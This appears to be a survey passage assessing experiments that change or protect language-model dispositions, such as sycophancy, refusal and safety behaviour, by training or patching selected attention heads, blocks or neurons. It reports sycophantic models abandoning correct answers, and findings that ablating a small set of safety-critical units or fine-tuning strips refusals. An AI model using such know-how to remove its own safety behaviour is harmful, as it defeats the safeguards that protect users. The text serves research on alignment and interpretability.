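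## Changing refusal, sycophancy and other dispositions through selected parts

The rules that Ramnauth and Scassellati taught, such as asking who an email is for, each apply to one kind of request. Developers also want to change broader dispositions, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests or stands by a correct answer when a user objects. A disposition can show in conversations about almost any subject, so changing one is a harder test of targeted change than changing a single fact or skill.

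Training data can cover only a few of those situations. A model trained on quiz questions not to give in when a user writes "Are you sure?" may have become less sycophantic in general, or it may only have learned how to respond to that question. Testing it on more quiz questions wouldn't show which of these happened.

A good disposition can also be too strong. A model that refuses every request would be useless in practice, but it would get a perfect score on a test that counts only how often it helps with harmful requests. The same is true of a model that never changes its mind, if the test counts only how often it gives in to pressure.

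### What a convincing experiment has to measure

Suppose researchers train a few heads or blocks and the model becomes less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. To show that they changed the disposition, and that their choice of parts mattered, they would need to measure four things:

- The behaviour on new kinds of prompt. For a model trained on quiz questions, these could be conversations in which the user states a political opinion or shares a weak essay.
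- General ability, along with other dispositions that the training might have changed by accident.
- A matched control with randomly chosen parts.
- The behaviour after later training. Developers often adapt a finished model to a new purpose, and Li and Kim (2026), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, cite findings that this can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when the new data are harmless.

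### Locating a preference

Developers shape many dispositions through preference training. People mark the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the training makes the model more likely to produce responses of that kind.

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, looked for the blocks that carry the effect of such training. The study used two versions of Llama-3.2 1B, a small model with 16 blocks: the base version, which only predicts text, and the Instruct version, which Meta trained further to act as an assistant. The prompts were 80 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. For each pair, Chaudhury measured how strongly a model favours the preferred response y⁺ over the rejected response y⁻, given the prompt x:

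margin = log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)

Both models then processed the same text, and Chaudhury copied the activations at one layer of the Instruct model into the base model. If the margin rose, the copied activations carried something that favours the preferred response. The margin rose most for layers in the middle of the model and changed little for early or late layers. Copying in random noise or the base model's own activations had almost no effect.

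Chaudhury also used LASSO regression to find the layers where the difference between the two models' activations best predicts the size of the effect. LASSO sets the coefficients of unhelpful layers to zero. Only layer 8 kept a non-zero coefficient, which Chaudhury takes as confirmation that the preference is concentrated there. But the coefficient was negative (−0.18), so a larger difference at layer 8 went with a smaller gain. One wouldn't expect this if that difference were the source of the gain.

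When Chaudhury did the reverse and copied activations from the base model into the Instruct model, the margin barely changed. This also weakens the case for a bottleneck in the middle. The middle activations are enough to raise the margin in the base model, but they don't seem necessary in the Instruct model. Its other blocks can apparently still favour the preferred response when one layer's activations come from the base model.

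The small effect of patching late layers is also puzzling. If the patch replaces the whole residual stream after the last block, only the final rescaling and matrix multiplication remain, so the base model should produce almost the same output as the Instruct model. A small effect would then mean that the Instruct model hardly favours the preferred responses more than the base model does. Alternatively, the patch may have replaced only part of the stream.

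Chaudhury acknowledges that the experiment covers only one model family, a subset of one dataset, single layers and linear methods. Unlike the other version, the Instruct model has also learned to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and the patch may have transferred some of that along with preferences. The study involved no training, so it provides no evidence about targeted change.

Different ways of measuring the same disposition in the same model can also identify different parts. In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) ranked the attention heads of Qwen2.5-7B by how well their activations distinguish truthful answers from untruthful ones, once using linear probes and once using small networks that can detect more complicated patterns. The two lists of the top 48 heads barely overlapped.

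Zhan and colleagues then steered models towards truthfulness by adding a vector to the outputs of the chosen heads while the models ran. Across several models, their method improved on the probe-based one by an average of 20% in relative terms, and they report that the chosen heads also worked on tasks other than the one used to find them. Some of the improvement may come from the way their method adjusts how strongly it steers each head, rather than from its choice of heads. Still, if two reasonable measurements produce almost entirely different lists of heads, neither list is good evidence of where truthfulness is located.

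### Preference training in one band of blocks

If preference training takes effect in the middle blocks, training only those blocks might work as well as training all of them. Zhang and Dong (2025) tested this in *Hierarchical Alignment*, whose conclusions changed considerably between the first version and a revision with experiments from July 2026.

The first version divided Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen1.5-7B into thirds and added LoRA matrices to the attention parts of one third at a time. It predicted that training the lower third would improve grammar, the middle third logic, and the upper third factual accuracy and reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 judged pairs of responses, and the score was the share of comparisons won minus the share lost.

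| Blocks trained | Grammar | Logic | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower third | +0.52 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Middle third | +0.53 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Upper third | +0.63 | +0.10 | +0.07 |

Grammar improved most, whichever blocks were trained. The upper third did best on all three measures, including grammar, so these scores don't support separate functions for the three bands. Training all the blocks raised the grammar score by 0.62 but lowered the logic score by 0.12, which the paper calls an "alignment tax". The paper is inconsistent about whether the scores for the three bands are relative to the original model or to the one with all blocks trained, so it is hard to tell how much of this loss was avoided by training a single band.

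The revision no longer gives the three bands separate functions and treats them only as positions in the model. An audit had found that earlier runs split text incorrectly at the boundary between prompt and response, and the revision's main results use no models from those runs. The new experiments used Llama-3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, with 10,000 preference pairs for training.

Both versions used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training. Write Δ⁺ for how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response, and Δ⁻ for the same quantity for the rejected one. DPO minimises

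loss = −log σ(β(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻))

where β is a constant and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Before training, Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ are both zero, so σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. The loss falls as the model learns to favour the preferred responses. The table shows how far it fell on pairs that Zhang and Dong had kept out of training, averaged over three runs.

| Where they added LoRA matrices | Fall in loss, Qwen2.5-7B | Fall in loss, Llama-3.1 8B |
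|---|---|---|
| Middle third | 0.016 | 0.030 |
| All blocks, with the same number of trained weights | 0.008 | 0.025 |
| All blocks, with about three times as many | 0.019 | 0.039 |

Concentrating a fixed number of trained weights in the middle therefore lowered the loss more than spreading them over the whole model. In Qwen, training the middle third lowered the loss about 85% as much as the larger full version did. As in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, the higher rank may explain some of the advantage of concentrating the weights. But when Zhang and Dong tried other bands of the same size, the loss was lowest for bands in or near the middle, which supports choosing that depth.

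A lower loss did not reliably lead to better answers, as judged by two newer language models, DeepSeek-v4-pro and GPT-5.5, which compared responses to 1,000 prompts. For Qwen2.5-7B, both judges chose the version trained in the middle blocks more often than the version with the same number of trained weights spread out, by 8 and 5 percentage points, though the 5-point difference was within the margin of uncertainty. For Llama, both chose the spread-out version more often, by about 8 points, even though its loss was higher.

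The two kinds of measurement also gave different results when Zhang and Dong switched off parts of a finished adaptation. In the Llama model with LoRA matrices in every block, switching off the matrices in the middle third of the blocks raised the loss the most, so those blocks mattered most for predicting which response people prefer. But it made no clear difference to the quality of written answers. Switching off the lower third reduced quality the most, by 0.45 on a five-point scale.

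Using language models as judges is a weakness because they may share unmeasured biases. Zhang and Dong added a human comparison in which three of the revision's authors read Chinese translations of the responses without knowing which model had produced each one. They favoured the models with all blocks trained over those with only a selected band near the middle trained, by 9 points for Qwen and 7 for Llama, but with only 120 prompts per model, either difference could be chance. The revision also has no comparison with randomly selected blocks, which its authors list as a limitation.

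In a smaller run on a second preference dataset, no trained version of either model scored higher than the original, whichever blocks Zhang and Dong trained. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a preference learned in the middle blocks carries over to new kinds of prompt.

### Training the heads behind sycophancy

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, tested sycophancy by asking models factual and mathematical questions and then objecting, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Llama-2 13B Chat wrongly admitted a mistake almost every time, and it switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 81% of cases.

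They searched for the attention heads responsible with path patching, which measures a part's direct effect on the output. The model reads the objection, but the researchers replace one head's output with its output from a similar prompt in which the user agrees. Write a for the model's score for starting its reply with "Apologies" and s for its score for starting with "Yes", as in "Yes, I'm sure". The tendency to apologise is

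F = a / (a + s)

and a head's importance is the relative change in F when its output is replaced. If F falls from 0.80 to 0.76, the head has an effect of 5%, which is about the size of the largest effect in Llama-2 13B.

The 64 heads with the largest effects make up about 4% of the model's heads. They attended more to the user's objection than other heads did, and silencing them one after another lowered the rate of apologies from 100% to 18%. So they are involved in giving in to objections, though the model may also need them for other things.

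Chen and colleagues then trained only these heads and froze everything else, a method they call pinpoint tuning. The training examples showed a model standing by right answers and correcting wrong ones. The table compares pinpoint tuning with other ways of training Llama-2 13B. The columns show, in order, how often the model stood by its answer without apologising, how often it kept a right answer, and its maths accuracy on GSM8K.

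| What they trained | Stood by its answer | Kept a right answer | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% | 18.9% | 33.9% |
| All weights | 61.6% | 84.1% | 25.3% |
| 64 selected heads | 71.9% | 86.7% | 35.5% |
| 64 random heads (average of five sets) | 60.1% | 74.1% | — |
| LoRA on the whole model | 70.0% | 79.7% | 37.9% |
| LoRA on the selected heads | 86.3% | 86.2% | 36.9% |

Randomly chosen heads account for most of the gain here too. They raised the share of correct answers that the model kept by 55 points, and choosing the heads by path patching added another 13. Selection helped more here than in LoFiT, where it added 4 points, and the 13-point gain is well outside the spread between the random sets, which had a standard deviation of about 5 points.

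However, a model that never changed its answer would keep every right answer, so this score partly rewards a model just for sticking to its answers. Accuracy after the objection is a more useful measure. It was 47.6% with the selected heads and 45.9% with the random sets, whose results varied by about 1.4 points either way. The selected heads made the model more likely to keep its answer, but they hardly changed how often a user would end up with the right one.

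Pinpoint tuning largely preserved general ability. In four models with 7 to 70 billion weights, scores on reasoning, maths and programming tests rose, or fell by less than 2.5 points. Training all the weights did much more damage, cutting Mistral-7B's score on one reasoning test from 66% to 8%. But applying LoRA to the whole of Llama-2 13B also preserved its reasoning and maths scores, so limiting the change may be enough to protect them, regardless of where in the model it is made.

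Pinpoint tuning had its weakest result on new kinds of prompt. Chen and colleagues gave their trained Llama-2 13B a different sycophancy test, with questions about language research, philosophy and politics in which the user states a view. The original model chose the answer that matched the user's view 83.5% of the time, compared with 81.3% after pinpoint tuning and 80.7% after training all the weights.

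Chen and colleagues describe this as generalisation, but the drop of about two points is tiny compared with the change on the original test. The model learned to keep its answer when a user questions it, but remained almost as likely as before to agree with a user's opinions. PCGU's improvement on one measure of gender bias likewise barely carried over to another. Either the selected heads deal with only one form of sycophancy, or the training examples were too similar to teach anything broader. Training the same heads on more varied examples would help to show which explanation is right.

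### Keeping safety behaviour during later training

Selecting parts can also help protect a disposition that a model already has. Li and Kim proposed that safety training mostly teaches a model one choice, whether to fulfil or refuse a request, and a few standard ways of refusing. If so, the training changes only what the model does with its existing knowledge of how to carry out harmful requests, and a small number of units might be enough for the new behaviour.

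One study sorted the units of two Llama chat models by whether they matter for safety, general usefulness, both, or neither. The safety-only units made up 1.3% of Llama-2 7B and 1.4% of Llama-3 8B. Ablating them sharply reduced the models' refusals but had a much smaller effect on their average score across six general tests, which fell by 1.3 points in Llama-2 and 3.6 in Llama-3.

Llama-3 comes close to a double dissociation. Ablating the units for general usefulness lowered its score on the general tests by 17 points but only slightly weakened its refusals. The same experiment weakened Llama-2's refusals considerably more, so the two groups were less separate in that model. Some of the contrast also comes from the procedure, because Li and Kim set the size of each group by how much removing it harmed safety or usefulness, and the groups ended up different sizes. Ablating a random 1.3% of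 units would be a fairer comparison than ablating a larger group already known to matter little.

These units are evidence for specialisation among neurons, and Li and Kim conclude that the neuron is the basic functional unit for safety. They also compared a model's internal vectors for a harmful request followed by the start of a refusal with its vectors for the same request followed by the start of a compliant answer. In models with safety training, the two sets of vectors differed greatly in every block, including the earliest. This shows only that information distinguishing refusal from compliance is present throughout the model, but it fits poorly with the idea that safety is confined to a few middle blocks.

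*Alignment-weighted DPO* reports that switching off the neurons most critical for reasoning made the model's reasoning much worse but left its safety behaviour largely intact. The paper interprets this separability as a weakness, because safety behaviour that involves little reasoning may fail when someone disguises a harmful request.

In their most practically relevant finding, Li and Kim report that freezing certain safety-critical components lets a model keep its safety behaviour while it learns new tasks. Selective fine-tuning usually changes only the selected parts, but here they are the only parts that stay the same. This addresses the requirement that a disposition survive later training, but it works only if whoever does the training keeps those parts frozen.

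Li and Kim also trained the redundant units, which had mattered for neither safety nor usefulness, to make the model safer. They report that this achieved the safety goal with little loss of general ability. This result counts against the assumption that one should train the part that already produces a behaviour. Unused parts may be better places to add a disposition, because changing them disturbs the model's other abilities less.

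### Repairing a model with another model's activations

An exploratory experiment from 2026 repaired a model's behaviour without retraining it. The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a copy that gave bad medical advice after further training. The experimenter gave both models the same medical question, replaced the copy's values at 17 attention heads with the original's, and then let the copy write its answer.

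The experimenter chose the heads by searching 1,008 units, consisting of every attention head and eight groups of MLP neurons per block. The search first scored promising units one at a time by how far copying each one moved the model towards safe options on multiple-choice questions. It then combined the best units, keeping one only if it improved the result without lowering a science score too much. The final set contained only heads, all in blocks 12 to 19.

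Another language model, which didn't know which answers came from which method, rated the answers to 36 new medical questions.

| Model or repair | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Bad model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Bad model with values copied at 17 heads | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Bad model with three safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Bad model with an instruction to be careful | 10 | 3 | 23 |

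Accuracy on an easy science test stayed at 100%, so copying the values didn't simply break the model. With only 36 questions, the gap between 27 and 30 safe answers could easily be due to chance. The experiment also worked on Llama-3.1 8B, though less completely and only after the experimenter adjusted the search. In that test, 19 of 30 answers were safe, compared with 3 for the bad model and 24 for the clean one.

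Because this patch is applied while the model runs, both models have to run for every answer, and the bad advice returns as soon as the copying stops. As with other activation patches, the copied values include the results of earlier blocks, so the 17 heads may only pass on the clean model's advice. The experiment didn't test whether training the same 17 heads would repair the bad model.

The search chose attention heads and no MLP neurons, although both were available and the bad training had changed the MLPs, not the heads. The units that training had changed most were not the ones that affected the behaviour most. Weight patching gave a similar result, with attention heads passing on a signal that began in other parts of the model. A good place to interrupt a behaviour may therefore differ from the place where training introduced it.

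The experimenter didn't test the matched control, 17 random units, on written answers. On the multiple-choice questions, copying the selected heads moved the score towards the safe answers by 8.0, compared with 1.5 for the random units. But copying the selected heads also raised the score on unrelated science questions by 4.3, compared with 0.2 for the random units, so part of the improvement may have been a general push towards right answers.

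Written answers matter here because the multiple-choice score was misleading. The instruction to be careful scored slightly higher than the three example answers, but the examples led to more than twice as many safe responses. The same doubt applies to Chaudhury's margins, which are based on the probabilities a model assigns to two existing responses, not on what it would write itself.

The same experimenter also found a side effect that tests of general ability would not reveal. Silencing 17 units in the clean Qwen model to weaken three traits (sycophancy, agreeableness and conscientiousness) raised its psychopathy score from 9% to 35%, and also raised its scores for narcissism and manipulativeness. Accuracy on a control test fell by only 7 points. The scores come from one model answering about 150 two-option questions per trait, so they are weak evidence of how it would behave in conversation.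 They are still a good reason to measure dispositions that nobody intended to change.

### Which requirements remain unmet

| Experiment | New kinds of prompt | General ability | Matched control | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhury | Not tested | Not tested | Noise and the model's own activations | Not tested |
| Zhang and Dong, revised version | No gain on a second dataset | Similar instruction-following wherever they trained | The same number of weights spread over all blocks | Not tested |
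| Chen and colleagues | Small gain | Mostly preserved | Five random sets of heads | Not tested |
| Li and Kim | Harmful requests with and without a system prompt | Six tests after ablation | Other groups of units, of different sizes | Safety kept by freezing units |
| Copying values at 17 heads | New medical questions only | One easy science test | Random units, on multiple-choice questions only | No training |

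Training selected parts didn't produce a large change in a disposition on new kinds of prompt in any of these experiments. Chen and colleagues came closest, but they didn't include random heads in that test, so even the two-point gain may be unrelated to which heads they chose.

None of these studies trained selected parts to change a disposition and then checked that the change survived ordinary further training. Li and Kim's frozen units show that a change can be protected if whoever trains the model later keeps those units frozen. A lasting change would have to survive training that can update every weight, and survive it better than the same change made in random parts.
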